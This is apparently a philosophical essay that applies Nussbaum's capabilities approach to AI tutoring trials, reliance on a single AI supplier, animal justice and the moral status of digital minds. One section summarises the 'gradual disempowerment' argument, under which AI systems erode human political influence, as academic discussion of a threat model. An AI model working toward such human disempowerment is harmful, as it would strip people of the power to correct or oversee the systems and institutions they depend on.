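A tutor is meant to leave people with abilities they can use alone. A student who has learned algebra from an AI tutor can still do it after the subscription ends, so a good tutor can make her capability more secure. Trials reported in 2026 gave conflicting results on whether AI tutors help students learn.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. They randomly assigned some instructors' classes a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with more uncertainty. Students with access also participated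 much less in online discussions, quizzes and other course activities. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their families to go to college.

A trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone had the opposite result. Ghahramani (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Researchers asked teachers to use Google's Gemini in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial included 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, and those with the Gemini tutor gained 0.26 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 60th percentile.

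*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial, the clearest test of what students can do alone. It covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students took without AI.

The instructors' control over the design, which Li and colleagues credit, can't be the whole explanation, because the instructors in Maryland also selected the tutor's course materials and could choose between direct instruction and a tutoring mode. How students used the tools may matter more. In Maryland, about 74% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. In Li and colleagues' trial, most instructors made students attempt a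 problem and explain their reasoning before seeing the answer. But neither trial directly compared these two ways of using a tutor, and Li and colleagues say theirs was too small to show which designs worked best.

The trials also measured different things. A final grade can include homework that a student did with the tutor open, so the Maryland result is a less direct measure of unaided skill. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by AI Hub for Education, counts 52 causal studies, up from 20 in its previous review, and still calls the evidence sparse.

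### One supplier behind many capabilities

A person might use one company's AI system to learn, get medical advice, look for work and keep in touch with friends. If the system fails, she could lose all of these at once. Suppose ten capabilities each depend on an AI service that works 98% of the time.

| | Ten independent suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
| She has all ten | 82% of the time | 98% of the time |
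| She lacks at least one | 18% of the time | 2% of the time |
| She lacks all ten | Practically never | 2% of the time |

On average, she lacks 0.2 capabilities in both cases. The single supplier does much better on a conjunctive standard because the capabilities it supplies fail together, just as shortfalls overlap when scores are correlated. But each failure is far worse. Someone who has lost only her medical service can look for another online, while someone who has lost everything may have no way to look for help. A shared supplier can therefore make repair slower, and the table doesn't account for that delay.

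Suppose a million people each face a 1% chance of losing a service in any given year. With many small, independent suppliers, about 10,000 people lose it every year. With one supplier, everyone loses it in one year out of 100, and nobody loses it in the other 99. Read literally, Nussbaum's rule would favour the single supplier, because a society with many small suppliers would fail to meet it every year. But when only 10,000 people lose the service, they can borrow from their neighbours or switch to another company, which isn't possible when everyone loses it at once.

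A second supplier solves much of this problem if people can switch easily. If two companies each offer all ten services, each works 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, a person is without the services only 0.04% of the time. This benefit disappears if both companies rent the same data centre, and it shrinks if customers can't take their records with them.

Changing supplier is hardest when the company supplies a relationship. Suppose a company that runs an AI companion service goes bankrupt and sells the service to another company. The buyer might keep the companions as they are, change them or shut them down, and the users would have no say.

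Whether talking to an AI companion counts as affiliation in Nussbaum's sense is debatable, and some users might be better off without one. But a user who did depend on one would be in much the same position as Vasanti with her brothers' loan, because other people could end the arrangement without asking her. If the companion were sold, she could also have to choose between keeping the relationship and keeping her conversations private. She might not want the new owner to have her old chats, but without them the companion might no longer know her.

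### Keeping the benefits and losing the power to defend them

People can sue a failed company or vote for better rules, as long as courts and governments still respond to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could erode this influence even if no system ever rebels and no single breakthrough occurs.

1. Governments and businesses serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
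2. As AI systems become better or cheaper at human work, competition pushes governments and businesses to use them instead.
3. Those institutions then need people's cooperation less, so strikes, votes and boycotts have less effect.
4. A loss of influence in one area speeds up losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.
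5. People could end up permanently unable to change how their society is run.

Kulveit and colleagues don't use Nussbaum's list, but they describe a loss of security that can come before any loss of health, housing or education. People might stay above those thresholds for years while losing the means to stay there. If they lost all political influence, they would fall below the threshold for control over their environment, but their other capabilities could become insecure long before that.

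The earlier arithmetic shows how slowly the damage could appear. Suppose that people have a 1% yearly chance of losing each of ten capabilities, and that their political power gives them a 50% yearly chance of regaining each one they lose. In the long run, 82% of them have all ten. If they lose that power and the chance of regaining a capability drops to 5%, the share with all ten falls to 75% after one year, 40% after ten years and eventually 16%, so a survey in the first year would miss most of the damage.

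*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who are losing their jobs may vote to slow AI development while their votes still count. But slowing down would put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't, and a gradual loss of power may never produce a moment when most people feel they have to act.

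A more basic reply is that people already depend on institutions they don't control. Few city dwellers could feed themselves if the shops closed, and a patient under anaesthetic relies entirely on the surgeon. Specialisation has made people less self-sufficient, but it has made many of their capabilities more secure. Vasanti's second loan still left her dependent on a lender, but it was safer than her first because she knew the terms and could meet them by working.

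This reply shows that dependence needn't make a capability insecure, but it doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, who worry that institutions will stop depending on people. A hospital today needs nurses, who can strike, and a public hospital also needs money from a government that wants patients' votes. If AI systems did the nursing and produced most of the tax revenue, patients could have better care but less power to object if the government withdrew it.

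People can keep receiving benefits without having much political power. Oman, one of McAuliffe's examples of a country that provides social rights without democracy, gets most of its public revenue from oil and gas, so its government depends less on taxing its citizens. It has still provided health care and schooling for decades. Many countries also look after young children well, although children have less power than Omani adults. These cases count against the idea that people lose their benefits as soon as nobody needs their work. But they are milder than the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, because Oman still needs human workers and soldiers, and children have parents who can vote and protest for them.

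Legislators could require AI companies to let customers move their records and to keep essential services running through a bankruptcy. They could also give people a right of appeal to a human court. Legislators have most reason to pass such laws while they still need people's votes and taxes, which may be long before anyone has lost a capability.

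## Capability lists for animals and for possible digital minds

Parents can vote and protest for their children, but animals have nobody to do this for them unless people choose to. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum argues that justice covers every sentient animal, meaning any animal that has its own point of view and can feel pain and pleasure. Chicago magazine's *Bless the Beasts* quotes the later book's central claim, that each such animal should have "the opportunity to flourish in the form of life characteristic for that creature".

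Different animals live differently, so they need different lists. In The New Republic's *Martha Nussbaum’s Case for Animal Rights*, Nussbaum explains that each kind of animal would have its own central capabilities, and that an animal receives minimal justice if it is above a reasonable threshold for them. As with people, it must be above the threshold for every capability on its list.

Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, calls it a waste and a tragedy when a creature has a valuable innate ability and never gets to use it. She differs here from utilitarians, who count only pain, pleasure or satisfied preferences. An animal kept in a small cage all its life may not miss roaming freely, because it has never done so. She thinks keeping a horse, an elephant or a gorilla immobile would be wrong even if the animal were comfortable.

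### An elephant's list

In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2004) asks what each of the ten capabilities on her human list would mean for animals. The table applies her answers to elephants, for the capabilities where elephants differ most from people.

| Heading | What a person is owed | What an elephant is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Life | A life of normal length | Protection from killing for sport or ivory, and a painless death if it is old and suffering |
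| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression and worship | Room to roam, in surroundings that stimulate its senses |
| Practical reason | The chance to form and follow a plan of life | Support for whatever goals it is able to form |
| Affiliation | Friendship, and protection from discrimination | A herd led by an older female, and a legal status that respects it |
| Control (political) | A vote and free speech | A guardian who can go to court for it |
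| Control (material) | Property and work on equal terms | A secure habitat |

An adult human who never had the chance to learn to read is below a threshold, but an elephant that can't read is not. An elephant kept alone in a zoo is below the threshold for affiliation, however good its food and medical care are.

Nussbaum makes opportunities the goal for people. Animals can't weigh their options as adult humans can, so she thinks it is usually right to aim at functionings for them instead, though she counts a species' freedom to live in its own way as part of its good. Aiming at functionings makes an elephant's thresholds easier to check, because an observer can see whether it roams and keeps company.

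Setting the levels is harder. In *Can Applied Ethics Lead to Justice for Animals?*, Crary and Gruen (2025) object that Nussbaum's method seems to let her defend animals without knowing much about them. Such knowledge matters. Even a single list for all elephants is too coarse, because males leave the herd in their teens and a lifelong place in it would suit only females.

### Why a species norm should apply to an individual

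Nussbaum uses a *species norm*, an ethically evaluated account of how members of a species live, to judge whether an animal has decent opportunities. The philosopher James Rachels defended the opposing view, *moral individualism*, which holds that only a creature's own capacities matter, whatever its species. *Our fellow creatures* (McMahan, 2005) also defends individualism, against the claim that being human is enough to give someone a higher moral status than an animal.

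Nussbaum replies by comparing a child who has a severe cognitive disability with a chimpanzee. Some of their capacities may be similar, but the child has lost forms of life she might otherwise have had, while the chimpanzee may be flourishing. The child will live among people who talk, and she cannot flourish as a chimpanzee does. Nussbaum concludes that society has a duty to make great efforts to teach the child language, but no such duty to the chimpanzee.

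An individualist can accept much of this. If the child will live among people who talk, language will help her more than it would help the chimpanzee, and that is a fact about her own life. Her species is also evidence about what she might learn. But neither point shows that species membership matters in itself.

Someone like Sesha, who will never reach some of the human thresholds, is a harder case for Nussbaum than a chimpanzee with an exceptional gift for sign language. The species norm doesn't entitle the chimpanzee to lessons, just as Nussbaum's human list doesn't entitle a gifted pianist to a concert hall. But by that norm, Sesha falls short however much anyone does for her, whereas an individualist would ask what would improve her life.

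The best defence of the norm here is Nussbaum's political argument that a separate standard would make it too easy for governments to avoid expensive obligations. But a carer can't tell from the norm which kind of help will work. The norm is more convincing as a presumption about what to try than as an account of what is good for every individual.

The norm also depends on moral judgments that don't come from nature. Nussbaum accepts this, since she leaves out human powers such as cruelty. *Nussbaum on the Animals* (2006) asks whether it helps to say that an animal in pain is also deprived of a "good" capacity to move, as opposed to a merely natural one. For a hen in a cramped cage, this may add little, because the hen's suffering is reason enough to object. The deprivation matters when the animal doesn't suffer. If a farmer could drug the hen so that it felt content, someone who cares only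 about how it feels would no longer object to the cage.

### Predators and prey

A wild tiger kills roughly fifty deer-sized animals a year, so its capability to live as tigers do requires the deaths of about 500 other animals over ten years.

Nussbaum says that a tiger's capability to kill small animals has no value in itself, but that its capability to use its predatory nature may be valuable if the tiger would otherwise suffer from frustration. She reports that the Bronx Zoo gave a tiger a large ball on a rope, whose weight and resistance simulated a gazelle's, and that the tiger seemed satisfied.

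The ball works because keepers feed the tiger, and that meat usually comes from other animals. According to The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*, she proposes in her 2023 book that people should ideally replace predation with humanely killed or laboratory-grown meat and encourage tigers to develop substitute behaviour. She accepts that nobody yet knows how to manage such a change. Laboratory-grown meat would remove the conflict between predators and prey, but only for predators that people could feed.

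OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, a critical review of Nussbaum's book, argues that the species norm loses its critical force if people may change what predators typically do. If a tiger can flourish without hunting, perhaps a pig can flourish without rooting in the soil. Nussbaum can answer that hunting, unlike rooting, has a victim. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it comes from the interests of the prey, not from the norm for tigers.

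### Whether all wild animals could reach their thresholds together

Removing every predator would still leave most young animals below a threshold for length of life. In a stable population, an average of two of a female's young survive to replace her and her mate. If she bears b young in her lifetime, the share that live long enough to breed is

2 / b.

The numbers of young in the next table are rough illustrations.

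| Animal | Young per female | Share that live to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 5 | 40% |
| Deer | 10 | 20% |
| Rabbit | 30 | 7% |
| Cod | 5 million | 0.00004% |

Most cod die as eggs or larvae, probably before they can feel anything, but a young rabbit is plainly sentient. If each doe had ten fawns and all of them lived to breed, the deer population would grow fivefold every generation. After five generations it would be more than 3,000 times as large, and the deer would starve. Saving every fawn from predators would therefore make it impossible to feed their descendants, unless births also fell.

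In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum prefers sterilisation to hunting for limiting animal populations. Contraception could in principle let each elephant raise about two calves and see them grow up, which might meet the thresholds for both life and family. Nobody could do this for every rabbit, let alone every fish. With anything like present knowledge, the thresholds can't be met for all wild animals at once.

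One reply is that justice concerns only what people do. Crary and Gruen mention that more than 10,000 emperor penguin chicks died in 2022 when the sea ice melted beneath them as the climate warmed. People could stop causing deaths like these without interfering with any predator. But Crary and Gruen think Nussbaum pays too little attention to the economic system that rewards the damage. In her book, Nussbaum also defines injustice as "wrongful thwarting", which might seem to clear people of blame when a fawn dies in a hard winter.

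Nussbaum thinks that failing to help animals can also be wrong. Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder* points out that, on her view, letting a wild animal die of a treatable illness is unjust, and that protecting all wild animals would take massive interventions. In her *Response to Alasdair Cochrane*, part of a 2025 reply to critics, she confirms that all sentient animals have rights that the law must enforce. Her standard therefore becomes stricter as humans become more able to help. For example, letting animals die of a disease that no one could treat in 1900 may be unjust once there is a vaccine and a drone to deliver it.

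*Justice, Environment and Virtue in Martha Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach*, a 2017 thesis by Newbrook, accepts most of Nussbaum's account but argues against extending justice to wild animals. Excluding them would make the standard far easier to meet, but it is hard to decide which animals to exclude, since roads, farms and climate change now affect most habitats.

### Conflicts between people and animals

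Some conflicts between people's thresholds and animals' thresholds look easier to remove. Nussbaum worries that some people can't stay healthy, or can't afford to, on a vegan diet. She treats this as a tragic choice and, following Hegel, wants people to change the circumstances that force it. Milburn (2025), in *Let Them Eat Hake?*, accepts this method but thinks she applies it badly, because she recommends fish and free-range eggs as a transition while admitting that their production is unjust. He suggests plant-based and cultivated meat, animals that aren't sentient (possibly oysters), and farms that never slaughter. These options could remove the conflict over diet, as Kerala's school meals removed one over schooling.

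Medical research is a harder case. Nussbaum would allow some experiments that cause animals disease, pain and death, if they are necessary for a major human capability. She wants researchers to use less complex animals where possible, improve their conditions and look for alternatives such as computer simulations. She also wants people to acknowledge publicly that these experiments violate the animals' basic entitlements. Until the alternatives exist, a society can stop failing these animals only by ending research that some patients may need.

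### Digital minds

It is unsettled whether any AI system is sentient. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, may already have wellbeing, though they don't claim to prove it. They combine leading theories of belief, desire and pleasure with leading theories of what makes a life go well. For example, if wellbeing can consist in getting what one wants, a system with desires could be better or worse off.

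This may not be enough for Nussbaum, who requires sentience. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) report that experts disagreed about whether welfare requires subjective experience. Some thought goals and preferences might be enough, while others held that only experiences can be good or bad in themselves for anyone. Only the first view would give a claim to a system with strong desires but no experiences.

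Work on capabilities and AI has mainly been about people. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) treats AI as a technology that affects human capabilities, as London and Heidari do. Neither paper proposes a capability list for AI systems themselves.

Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* warns that people could give digital minds too few rights or too many. The essay doesn't use capabilities, but its warning also applies to capability lists for digital minds. Owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work. If switching off a digital being or changing it enough counts as killing it, people could cause death on an enormous scale. The opposite danger is that digital voters could quickly outnumber human ones. In a country with a million human voters, a thousand digital voters whose number doubled every month would be the majority after ten months.

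Nussbaum's list for animals gives them legal standing and a guardian but no vote, which suggests a middle course for digital minds. But the list gives animals no vote because they can't take part in politics, and some digital minds presumably could. Denying those minds a vote would require a different reason, for example that a company could easily manufacture supporters.

### What a species norm lacks when people can copy and redesign a mind

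Biologists can learn what elephants need by watching them in places where they have lived for thousands of generations. A new kind of digital mind has no such history, and its makers choose its surroundings as well as its abilities. Each of the following operations raises a question that does not arise in setting the norm for elephants.

- **Copying.** If engineers copy a mind and delete the original, it is unclear whether anyone has died.
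- **Pausing.** A mind that someone pauses for fifty years may lose no experience of its own, but everyone it knew may be gone when it restarts.
- **Redesign.** Changing a mind's goals could resemble education, brain surgery or replacement by someone else. If the norm changes along with the mind, it can't show whether the change was a harm.

Even counting individuals is difficult. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts them by the relationships they occupy. Suppose one AI model holds a thousand conversations and all of them end. If the individual is the model, nobody has died, but if each conversation is a separate individual, a thousand have. The way individuals are counted could therefore determine whether the threshold for life is met for everyone or missed for a thousand individuals.

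Makers might also try to meet the thresholds by designing minds with modest needs. A company could build a mind that wants only to sort invoices and doesn't need companionship, variety or freedom. That mind would count as flourishing from its first day if it were judged by the norm for its own kind.

Dog breeding is a partial precedent for creating digital minds. Nussbaum accepts norms that people helped create, since she says a border collie's good may include strenuous training for what its breed does best. But pugs often struggle to breathe because people bred them for flat faces. If pugs are judged by what is typical of pugs, one that struggles to breathe counts as doing well. Comparing pugs with dogs in general avoids that result, but there may be no wider group to compare an entirely new mind with.

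Nussbaum's remarks on adaptive preferences, which people form by getting used to deprivation, help in some cases. In *Beyond Compassion and Humanity*, she cites experiments by the psychologist Martin Seligman in which dogs learned to be so helpless that they later had great difficulty starting to move on their own. If a company's invoice sorter could make its own plans and the company trained it never to want to, the company would be suppressing a capacity in much the same way, and the sorter's contentment would not justify the training.

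The case is different if the mind never had the capacity. Nussbaum agrees with Rachels that it makes no sense to complain that a worm lacks autonomy, so she has little basis for making that complaint about a mind built to be as simple as a worm. Perhaps the makers still did something wrong. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) suggests that makers may have responsibilities like those of parents, and most people would condemn parents who chose to have a child with fewer abilities so that it would be easier to satisfy. But the norm for human abilities supports that judgment, and there is no equivalent norm for the invoice sorter.

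So the makers of digital minds could satisfy a capability standard by building minds that need very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future filled with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On some views of wellbeing this future would be superb, and on others it would lose almost everything of value. Thresholds based on the norm for such machines would be easy to meet, but meeting them would not show which view is right.

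### Widening the set of beings who must reach a threshold

Nussbaum doesn't apply her animal lists to whole futures, but we can write the test that someone would use if they did. Let S be the set of beings that justice covers, k(i) the kind of being that i is, and t(k(i),j) the threshold in capability j for that kind. A future passes if

x(i,j) ≥ t(k(i),j) for every i in S and every j on the list for k(i).

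Recognising a new kind of being adds a list of requirements that every member of that kind must meet. Adding beings to S, like adding a threshold, can't make more futures acceptable. If S contains every wild rabbit, no future with a stable population of rabbits that each bear thirty young can pass, because most of the young must die before breeding. This is true even if every human being is treated justly.

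OpenGlobalRights' *The radical implications of justice for animals* argues that justice should cover any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which would include quintillions of animals, most of them insects. The essay allows that an ant might count for less than a person. A rule that adds up weighted shortfalls can give an ant less weight, but under the conjunctive rule an ant is either in S or not, and if it is in S, its falling below its threshold makes a future fail.

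Digital minds differ from wild animals in that people can decide whether to create them. A future with no digital minds automatically meets every requirement about them. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* advises against building systems whose moral status is unclear, and following that advice would keep S from growing.

The same logic has the unwelcome result that a future with no wild animals would pass a test that a future full of wildlife fails. Nussbaum gives no weight to numbers as such, and she says that a species' survival is not an issue of justice apart from harm to its members. If people used contraception to end all wild animal life, the last generation might have a complaint, because they could not raise young. After they died, there would be no wild animals left to fall below any threshold.
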